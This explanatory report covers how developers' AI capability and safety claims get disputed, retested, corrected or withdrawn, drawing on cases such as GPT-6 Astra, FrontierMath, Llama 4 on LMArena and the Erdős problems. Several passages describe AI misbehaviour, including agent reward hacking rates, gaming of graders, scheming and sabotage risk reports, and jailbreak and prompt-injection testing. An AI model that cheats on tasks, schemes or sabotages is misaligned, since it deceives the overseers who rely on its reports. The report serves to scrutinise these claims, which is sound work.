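# Disputed AI capability and safety claims: correction, withdrawal and third-party audit

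## What AI developers claim, and how a claim comes to be disputed

Companies that build large AI models regularly publish claims about them. A capability claim is about what a model can do, such as its test score or a mathematical problem it solved. A safety claim is that a risk is low, that a safeguard works, or that staff followed a safety procedure. Customers, insurers, investors and governments rely on these claims. Usually the company making a claim also ran the tests behind it, wrote the document that contains it, and hosts that document on its own website.

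A dispute can start when a researcher runs the same test and gets a different number, or when someone reads a long safety document and finds that the summary overstates the results. Sometimes the developer notices the mistake first. The possible next steps depend a good deal on the type of claim and on who holds the evidence.

### Where claims appear, and who checks them first

The shortest document is the launch post, which announces a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, is typical. Within a few lines, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports that the model scored 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, says it has already helped to solve long-standing open problems, and calls it the best-aligned model in the world ("aligned" means, roughly, behaving as its developers intend). Nobody outside the company has to approve such a post.

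If a developer gives evidence for a claim, it is usually in the system card, the document published with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers training data, responses to harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals), alignment tests and the controls on use inside the company. System cards have grown quickly. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) reports 6 pages of assessment in the June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. Length does not guarantee coverage. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards, the older form of the same document, and found technical categories in over 90% of them but safety-critical categories often in fewer than half.

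Outside testers sometimes contribute to a system card, but the formal checks are internal. The Astra card, for example, includes tests that OpenAI ran with the security company Gray Swan. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI then publishes the card on its *Deployment safety* site, along with addenda for later models. It also published the Astra card's safety summary as a separate blog post, so a mistake in the summary may need to be corrected in both places.

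The risk report is a newer kind of document, in which a developer argues, with evidence, how much risk its models pose. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from July 8, 2026 commits the company, which develops the Claude models, to publishing one every three to six months. Anthropic's own specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy then approve it and send it to the board. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too, but it commits to a full outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, requests one, or if the public version of a report on models able to automate AI research leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusion. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by researchers at the think tank GovAI, welcomed the reports as a gain in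 transparency but added that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

Claims also appear in preprints, which are research papers posted online before journal review. Preprint sites screen papers for topic and format but leave readers to judge the results. Executives also make claims on social media, where they decide how much checking to do before posting and may omit qualifications that the system card attaches to the same result.

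### Four kinds of claim

**A measured score** is the easiest claim to argue about productively. To settle a dispute, a critic needs the test questions, the marking rules, the checkpoint (the exact saved version of the model) and the scaffold (the software around the model during the test, such as its tools, prompts and retry rules). If the test and the model are both public, an outsider has much of this but usually lacks the marking rules and the scaffold. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists withheld prompts and missing instructions to graders as typical omissions when a developer reports how often its model refuses harmful requests.

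Outsiders with access to a model can test only some of the claims in its system card. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) picked out 56 safety claims on self-harm, violent content and bias from the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. An outsider could test 29 of them by sending the model prompts. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders could not rerun. Established public benchmarks had relevant prompts for only 17 of the 29 testable claims.

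Critics also make measurement errors. The same researchers reworded the benchmark's prompts and looked for cases where a model refused the original and complied with the new version. Automated graders flagged 312 cases, of which human reviewers confirmed 19. Even when a failure is confirmed, people can disagree about what the developer had claimed. In reporting a test of biased question-answering, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.8 "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues got the model to list ethnic slurs and counted this as a counterexample. Anthropic could fairly reply that the sentence described answers on that one test, and the critics could just as fairly respond that it reads as a general statement.

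**A discovery**, such as a proof or a candidate drug, is in some ways simpler to check because the result itself is the main evidence. Once a developer publishes a full proof, mathematicians or a proof-checking program can check it, and a literature search will show whether it is new. A candidate drug needs laboratory work, which is slower, but other laboratories can do it if they know the compound. Outsiders can therefore often decide whether the result is right, but they rarely have the record of how the model reached it, including the prompts, failed attempts and human help. OpenAI's statement that Astra "helped" to solve open problems could be true of a very wide range of contributions, and only the working records would narrow that range.

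**A judgement that a risk is low** needs far more support than a test score does. Vishwarupe and colleagues separate descriptive claims (the model got a certain score on a test) from normative ones (the model is safe enough), and they treat a number as normative once a developer uses it to justify a release or to argue that a safeguard is adequate. They judge that outsiders can check a standard capability benchmark fairly well but can barely check a conclusion about society-wide risk, so the claims with the largest consequences have the weakest public evidence. Actual risk reports fit this rough ranking.

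Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, puts the risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible". It defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic argues that its training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals, that its tests found no such goals, and that the model could hardly have hidden them. It grants that none of these claims is enough alone. A fourth claim, that the model has limited ability to reason covertly or carry out long plans, supports the argument that monitoring would catch sabotage that the other claims don't rule out. Settling a dispute over these claims would require the test records, training details and monitoring logs, as well as some agreement on what "very low" means, but outsiders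 have only the published text, with passages missing.

**A statement that staff followed a procedure** is the hardest for an outsider to check. In the Astra card, OpenAI states that it paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards until that work complied. Dated logs, approval records and interviews with staff could confirm or refute this, but the company normally holds all of them. The public tends to learn of lapses from the developer. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed in the update log for its safety policy that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. An outsider could not have noticed the late evaluations or checked that judgement. The current policy provides for a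 third party to review, about once a year, whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were safe.

### Measurement, inference and conclusion

Developers' system cards contain many sentences like this invented one: "The risk of misuse is very low." The sentence combines three things.

The measurement might be that testers sent the model 1,000 harmful requests and got usable help with 4. The inference is that this result also applies outside the laboratory, because the requests resemble what real attackers would try, the graders can recognise usable help, and the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The conclusion is that the remaining risk is "very low", and usually also that the company may go ahead with the release.

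Safety engineers have a similar scheme. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out a common notation with three parts: claims, the evidence for them, and the arguments that connect the two. A "defeater" is a reason the evidence may fail to support the claim. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) presents the notation as requiring an argument for why a test result is good enough, even when the result is linked directly to a claim.

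A critic can dispute the measurement, the inference or the conclusion. If the graders overlooked 20 harmful answers, the measurement is wrong, and the remedy is to correct the number to 24 in 1,000. If the requests were crude and real attackers are patient, the number can be correct but fail to support the inference. The developer then needs a better argument, which may mean harder tests or a narrower claim ("very low for unskilled users"). A critic may also accept the measurement and the inference but dispute the conclusion. At a rate of four in 1,000, 50,000 serious attempts a year would produce 200 usable answers. If a single one could help somebody make a weapon, "very low" is the wrong description, and the remedy is to change the conclusion and perhaps the decision about release.

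People in these disputes often argue about different parts of a claim, and correcting one part leaves the others unchanged. The change log of the Astra card gives a small example. On September 22, 2026, nineteen days after publication, OpenAI corrected a measurement by revising the scores on HealthBench, a set of medical evaluations it had run with the wrong configuration. On September 9, it had qualified an inference by expanding the limitations in the card's alignment section to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The card still includes the conclusion that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. All of this may be reasonable, but neither change addressed objections to that conclusion.

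Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use) for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation. It also argued that its tests showed Gemini did not meet these conditions. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers from Arcadia Impact, City St George's and SaferAI objected to much more than the test scores.

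The reviewers challenged the inference with two accidents that required no stealth. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out stray orders for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. CrowdStrike is a much better example, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion financial threshold that the reviewers themselves set for severe harm. DeepMind could also reply that it was writing about deliberate scheming and that both cases were mistakes. That reply would not refute the reviewers' narrower point that one harmful change, once accepted, can be enough to cause severe harm.

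The reviewers had a more basic objection to the conclusion, which was that DeepMind's paper never defined "severe harm". Elsewhere, the company had written that deciding what counts as severe was a matter for society. The reviewers had to supply a definition before they could assess the claim, and more testing would not have provided one.

### Why the developer holds the evidence

A developer that keeps its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on its own servers is the only party with the training records, the internal test results and the versions it never released. It also chooses which tests to run and what to report. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed outside assessment as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. Those with greater access worked under individually negotiated, confidential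 contracts, and the developers had substantial influence over timing, scope and publication.

The developer also has an interest in the answer, because it is competing on speed and market position while judging whether its own product is too risky to sell. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) takes its headline from a phrase critics often use for this. The criticism is partly fair, but a company's staff know the system better than anyone else, and an outsider working from public material alone will miss things they can see.

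Publishing everything would be a poor remedy. Anthropic gives four grounds for redaction, the removal of confidential material before publication: legal duties such as export controls and contracts with other parties, trade secrets, public safety, and personal privacy. On public safety, a full account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would help someone trying to build one, and details of a monitoring system can help people evade it. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside scrutiny, accept that many of these details are legitimately confidential.

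One problem is that the developer usually decides what to withhold. Anthropic removed text from its sabotage report if it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if it was commercially sensitive and the company saw no public benefit large enough to justify disclosure. In the second case, Anthropic was weighing its own interest against the public's, although it asked internal reviewers to comment on the cuts and planned to ask outside ones. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a rule for research papers that would partly address this problem. Researchers would show sensitive evidence to reviewers in confidence, and where even that is impossible, they would stop using the claim to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

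Somebody who thinks a published claim is wrong has four main routes:

- Test the claim from outside, using whatever access the public has.
- Ask the developer for a correction, which changes the claim and leaves the rest of the document standing, or for a withdrawal. If the claim appeared in a journal, the critic can also ask for a retraction, the journal's public notice that readers should no longer rely on the findings.
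- Press for a third-party evaluator to see the non-public evidence, either by reviewing a written report or by working inside the company. An assurance level, a grade based on the evaluator's access and on what it took on trust, can tell readers how much confidence the result deserves.
- Take the matter to a regulator or a court, which may have the power to demand evidence that the developer would not volunteer.

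## Testing a claim from outside, without the developer's help

Anyone who doubts a published score can often check it by running the test again. Most commercial models have an API, which lets outside software send prompts for a fee, and many benchmarks are free to download. To make the scores comparable, the tester uses the same model version, scaffold, prompts, effort setting and number of attempts as the developer. If any of these differ, the scores may differ even if the developer reported its result honestly.

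### Running the test again

Testers benefit from saving a dated copy of the claim before they start. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that five figures in the GPT-6 Astra launch post changed after publication. The model's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%, so two people could have taken different claims from the same page.

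Outside testers can have trouble getting the same model that a claim was based on, because developers sometimes update a model and keep its name. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds and runs reasoning tests, has two entries for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on its *Results* page. The September 2026 version scored 72.9% on the ARC-AGI-2 test. The October version, which has the same name with a date code added, scored 78.1%. Anyone who checked the September score against the October model would be off by about five points even if they ran the test correctly.

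Where a developer offers dated version names, outsiders can test the same version the developer did, unless the developer never sold it. OpenAI's o3-preview scored nearly 80% on the older ARC-AGI-1 test in December 2024. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that ARC Prize found weaker results for the o3 that OpenAI released to the public the following April.

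The scaffold can matter more than the model. TNW mentions one built by Nvidia that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to clearing every level. A retester without the developer's scaffold will usually write a plain one and get a lower score, and the developer can then reply that nobody uses the model that way. Nobody can rerun a test without its basic details, and these are sometimes missing. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford looked in Astra's system card for the method behind its hallucination score and could not find even the number of test items.

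The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on one setup, the model scored 62.7% at maximum effort, 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with reasoning switched off. A retester therefore can't assume that more effort gives a better result.

Developers don't always match settings in their own comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* adds that OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" setting but compared it with Fable at maximum, which inflates the cost difference if the extra effort barely improved Fable's score. Astra was also scored on all 122 tasks and Fable on only 113, because the leaderboard had dropped nine on which a fallback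 model was used. The nine missing tasks could explain some of the 5.5-point gap, though probably not all of it.

The number of attempts is easy to overlook. In the same launch, OpenAI reported that Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet test correctly on all five attempts. A model with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt would meet that standard on only 33% of questions, but would get at least one of five attempts right on more than 99.9%. A retester who doesn't know which rule the developer used could therefore report a very different score for the same model.

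Some runs crash, time out or end in a refusal. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts unfinished tasks as wrong. If a developer leaves such tasks out of the total and a retester marks them wrong, they will get different scores from identical answers.

### Two correct scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, and OpenAI investigated why.

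OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score of its model, Sol, to ARC Prize's test software. The software discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, and once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, it discarded the oldest part of the record too. Sol therefore had to work out each game afresh on every turn. OpenAI switched on two API features, one that keeps the reasoning and another that summarises old material instead of dropping it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

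The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair. That is a good reason to have a standard setup, but OpenAI was right that its customers use the model with those features on. In September, ARC Prize began publishing results from both kinds of scaffold, which it calls "harnesses". The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness adds the memory features that the model's developer designed.

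GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. In an announcement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, ARC Prize reported that Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter, at a computing cost of $4,100, and 70.3% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $24,200. Both scores are correct. The 100% supports the claim that Astra can master these games when used with OpenAI's own memory features, but the 70.3% is the score to use when comparing Astra with another company's model that has only the minimal interface.

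Comparing scores from different setups is misleading. After the September launch, a widely repeated comparison put GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% and Sol at 7.8%, but Astra's score used an adapter and Sol's used the Standard harness. TNW also printed this comparison and later acknowledged having done so. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score. The setup also affects how much Astra appears to have improved between September and November. Its score rose by nearly eight points with the Standard harness, but only from 99.9% to 100% with the adapter, because there was almost no room left to improve.

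These scores have some authority because ARC Prize runs the tests itself, on tasks it has not published. To test a commercial model, it has to send the tasks to the developer's servers, so it calls this set "semi-private". Under its ARC Prize Verified policy, the developer must not keep the data, but ARC Prize accepts that some may leak over time. It therefore releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year and monitors the gap between scores on public and hidden tasks, since a narrowing gap can mean that the hidden tasks have leaked.

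ARC Prize's donors include AI companies, but under its policy donors cannot delay, edit or withhold a result, and ARC Prize publishes their names. If it tests a model before release, it publishes the results no later than 30 days after the release. Board members and staff with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about it. Three outside academics review the method, but not every score. If ARC Prize has reason to think somebody targeted the hidden tasks, it investigates and can withdraw the result, announce the withdrawal and ban the offender from future tests.

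ARC Prize's practice is a little looser than its policy. It reports a single run rather than an average of several, so every score includes some luck. The policy caps a run at $10,000, but the standard runs of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra each cost more than twice that. According to the leaderboard's notes, it shows only systems costing less than $10,000. Applied strictly, that rule would remove Astra's 70.3% score but keep its 100% score.

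### How large a gap has to be

A benchmark score is an estimate from a sample of tasks, and another sample would give a slightly different score. Suppose a developer claims 80% on 500 tasks and an outsider gets 76% on 500 others of the same kind. Chance variation in a score is usually measured by its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. It is 1.8 percentage points for the developer's score and 1.9 for the outsider's. The standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.9²), or about 2.6 points.

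The gap of 4 points is therefore about 1.5 standard errors, and researchers conventionally require about two before they call a difference real. If the model were equally good in both tests, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The gap neither refutes nor confirms the developer's claim. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from 1 point in the model's favour to 9 points against it. With the same two scores, each test would need about 820 tasks for the gap to reach two standard errors.

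If the developer has published its result for each task, a better approach is to run the same 500 tasks and compare the results task by task. Most of the luck in a score comes from which tasks are in the sample, and using the same tasks removes it. Any difference between the two scores then comes only from the tasks on which the runs disagree.

Suppose the developer's run passed 400 tasks and the retest passed 380, with 30 tasks going from pass to fail and 10 from fail to pass. If the two runs were equally good, those 40 changes should split about evenly, with a standard error of √40, or 6.3, on the difference between the two counts. The actual difference is 20, which is more than three standard errors, so the 4-point gap that proved little before is now strong evidence that something changed. This advantage disappears if the runs disagree often. With 90 tasks going one way and 70 the other,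 the difference is still 20, but the standard error is 12.6, so the result is back to about 1.6 standard errors.

Few developers publish results task by task, though ARC Prize does so for its public ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tasks, along with the models' answers. Even a convincing gap between the developer's run and an outside run would show only that the two measured different things. A different scaffold could explain the gap as well as a false claim could.

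### Llama 4, FrontierMath and what changed afterwards

LMArena, then also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by having visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* notes that Meta had openly labelled the model experimental, but many people assumed it was the version they could download. The public version wrote more plainly and used fewer emojis.

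LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena then tested the public version, which finished behind several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews. The votes for the experimental model were real, but it was a mistake to read them as a score for the public version.

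Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond Meta. They analysed records of 2 million comparisons covering 243 models and found that a few large companies had tested many private versions and published only the results they liked. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. On the 80% test above, if 27 identical models were each given a fresh set of 500 tasks, the best score would be about 3.6 points too high on average. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed that Cohere had been unhappy with how often its models appeared.

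LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that a claimed boost of 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread. LMArena estimated that picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that the advantage fades as new votes come in. On its scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 52% of votes against the other model, while a 100-point lead means winning 64%, so the disagreement matters. New votes do correct lucky scores, but they don't stop a company from using private tests to learn what voters like and tuning its model to that. LMArena also said it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the Llama 4 episode a few weeks earlier.

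LMArena changed its rules. Under the policy in force by September (LMArena, 2025), it lists only publicly available models and marks a score as preliminary if the votes came in before the model's release. It also began keeping a public list of retired models and a log of changes to its method. It did not accept the two recommendations from Singh and colleagues that would have disadvantaged the large companies most, which were to publish every private score and to limit each company to about three private versions at a time. Under the September policy, companies could still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw the versions.

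The FrontierMath dispute concerned a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of them. When o3 went on sale in April 2025, Epoch tested it and found that it solved about 10%. OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch a later one of 290. With samples of that size, a 15-point gap is about four standard errors, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

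Epoch pointed out that OpenAI's higher score could also have come from a stronger scaffold, more computing power or the different problem set. The model had changed too, because OpenAI had tuned the released o3 for everyday use and speed. OpenAI's December chart had included a lower figure, close to Epoch's, for a less expensive way of running the test, but people remembered the headline number. The original claim may well have been true of the system OpenAI tested, but customers could not buy that system.

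The benchmark was also not fully independent of OpenAI, which had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the contributing mathematicians did not know this until o3's announcement. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open and arranged to withhold the solutions to a further 50 problems, so that it could check whether a model had been trained on the answers. The argument about o3's ability is now only of historical interest. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier by September 2026.

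### Measuring how often agents cheat

Outsiders can test safety claims about a model's behaviour in the same way. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public collection of 17 benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). One benchmark measures reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. Gray Swan tested the models in 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated.

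iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra as having the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both at 4.1%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In its report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says the target should be very close to zero because agents get chances to cheat many times a day.

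A gap between 1% and 50% is much too large to be luck, but the order at the top is less certain. A rate of 0.8% implies well over 100 runs, so Gray Swan must have repeated its scenarios, and repetition is strong evidence about those 25 situations but weaker evidence about others. CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave different results. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* lists Claude Opus 5.5 as the most honest model on that test, at 11%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was second at 39%, so every OpenAI model in that comparison scored 39% or worse. Newer models may explain some of the difference, but Opus 5.5 itself scored 11% on CheatBench and 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. The low ranking of Grok and Gemini models looks solid, because both tests put them near the bottom.

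The results also cover only one kind of misbehaviour. Google's Gemini 4 models came first on another Gray Swan benchmark, which tests resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Astra's 0.8% seems inconsistent with Mowshowitz's review, which warns users about reward hacking and describes the model as very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will reward. Both could be right if Astra avoids obvious cheating but still tailors its answers to the grader.

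Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings, but it also does business with companies it ranks. Besides its work on the Astra system card, it developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's models still did badly on the tracker, which is mildly reassuring about Gray Swan's independence.

### What public access cannot reach

An outsider can't run a model that the developer has not released. When OpenAI announced mathematical results from Astra before its launch, critics could at best try another model. Marcus, in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours using the public Claude Fable. This suggested that Astra was less far ahead than people had supposed, though it did not show that OpenAI's claim was false. Outside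 testing also could not identify the problems on which Astra had failed. Marcus objected that OpenAI had not listed them, which left readers with "a numerator without a denominator".

The developer of a public model can change the version partway through a retest without announcing it. Retesters can roughly check for this by repeating some of the early tasks at the end. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the version may have changed during the retest.

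Sometimes the benchmark itself is wrong, and even a careful retest will reproduce the error. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%, whoever runs the test. NIST, the US standards agency, warns evaluators to check their tasks for loopholes too, since models may have learned in training to exploit them. A model that passes a task through a loophole will probably pass the retest the same way.

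Contamination, where a model has trained on the test questions or on very similar material, has the same effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a poor guide to LMArena's live rankings because it is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge. That is fair, but many benchmarks in system cards are fixed sets too. Fresh, unpublished questions are the best remedy, although other outsiders can't check them.

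### Permission to test

Testing a safety claim can also break the developer's rules. To check how often a model refuses harmful requests, a researcher has to send it many of them, which looks like an attack. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, forbid users from bypassing its safety measures. A company can close the researcher's account and, in principle, sue. In the United States, researchers also worry about laws against computer hacking and breaking digital locks.

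In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for the same work. Since a company can't easily tell researchers from attackers, the paper also suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, and that anyone who lost an account should have a proper appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

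The idea came from computer security, where companies have long promised not to pursue people who report bugs responsibly. Longpre and a larger group developed it in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, so that developers could reproduce them, and disclosure programmes that cover harmful behaviour as well as security holes. They also wanted a central body to pass reports on to other developers, because a prompt that defeats one company's model often works on others.

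Developers have adopted parts of the 2024 proposal. After seeing a draft, OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to some research on model safety. In August 2024, Anthropic began offering up to $15,000, at first by invitation, for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of dangerous requests. Google's AI bug bounty of October 2025 excluded jailbreaks, which Google asked people to report through the product's feedback button. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can choose to adopt. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty for safety problems, which also excluded ordinary jailbreaks.

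Most of these programmes pay people for finding new flaws, not for checking published rates. Someone who reruns 1,000 harmful requests and confirms the developer's figure has nothing to submit for a reward, and may still have to explain the requests to the company's abuse team.

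## How developers correct or withdraw their own claims

A developer controls the page where its claim appears, so it chooses how to correct a claim it accepts was wrong. Journals follow written rules for this, while companies mostly follow their own habits. Companies' responses take six main forms, which differ considerably in what they leave for a reader to find a year later.

| Form | What a later reader can find |
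|---|---|
| Deleted post | Nothing at the original address. The wording survives only where other people quoted or saved it. |
| Silent edit | The new wording, with no sign that it is new. |
| Dated change note | When the claim changed and usually why. The old wording is there only if the note repeats it. |
| Revised document | The new version, and the old one too if the developer keeps it public. |
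| Withdrawal notice | The fact that the developer no longer stands behind the work, and usually the reason. |
| Reply defending the claim | The original claim, unchanged. The developer's reasons are often somewhere else, such as in a journalist's article. |

The old wording matters because other people will have repeated it, and someone who finds it in a slide deck or a news report needs a way to learn that the developer no longer makes the claim.

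### Deleted posts: the ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs erdosproblems.com, a catalogue of the many questions that Paul Erdős left unsolved. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Bloom objected at once, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. "Open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

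GPT-5 had found ten existing solutions that the person who maintains the list had missed, but the claim inferred from this went further and was wrong. Finding existing solutions is a useful ability, and The Decoder thought it was what mattered about the episode.

The researchers admitted their mistake and deleted most of the posts. Deleting a false claim stops people from reposting it from its source, but anyone who follows an old link finds neither the claim nor the admission, and the original wording is known mainly because journalists quoted it. A reply under the original post, saying that GPT-5 had found existing papers, would have preserved both the error and the correction.

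OpenAI later took more care with at least one of Erdős's problems. In May 2026 it had an AI-generated disproof of his unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. According to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on the blog of the Italian company noze, OpenAI sent the proof privately to outside mathematicians, including Bloom.

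### Dated corrections: First Proof and the Astra documents

First Proof is a set of ten research-level mathematics problems, written by specialists to test whether AI can produce proofs that survive expert review. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten and posted its attempts on February 14, 2026. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had at first thought its attempt at problem 2 was probably correct, but now believed it was wrong because of the organisers' official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. It still thought that at least five of the other attempts had a high chance of being correct.

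Later readers can learn from this post what OpenAI first believed, what it came to believe instead, and when and why it changed its mind. OpenAI also kept the failed attempt public with the other nine. It qualified the broader capability claim too, explaining that staff had sometimes suggested strategies to the model and, for some problems, had picked the best of several attempts. The main weakness is that the correction takes up only two sentences in the middle of a post mostly about successes. Someone who saw only the February 14 announcement could easily miss it.

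The change log in the GPT-6 Astra system card is easier to use because readers know where to look. But anyone who had copied the old HealthBench scores into a comparison would have to go back to the card to learn that OpenAI had corrected them.

OpenAI's changes to the launch post for Astra are harder to follow. The company lowered the stated hallucination rate to 2%, then restored the original figure, which was more than twice as high. Restoring it does not inform customers who read the post while it showed 2%, so a dated note would still have been useful.

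### A silent edit and a defence: the August 2026 credit dispute

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from an internal version of Astra. Each came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The proofs were therefore correct, and the dispute that followed was about credit.

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the ten problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", aQuote the software developer Willison (2026) recorded on the day it appeared. Several mathematicians knew of progress. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that one proof, which improved the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions, depended on an argument he and a collaborator had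 published in 2016. OpenAI's paper presented that argument as its own. Miller called this plagiarism in effect, and thought it was deliberate.

Another of the results settled a long-standing question in group theory by showing that some groups cannot be approximated in a certain way by simpler ones. The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit those ideas in the paper, but he complained that the company's publicity had made it sound as though the field was at a standstill.

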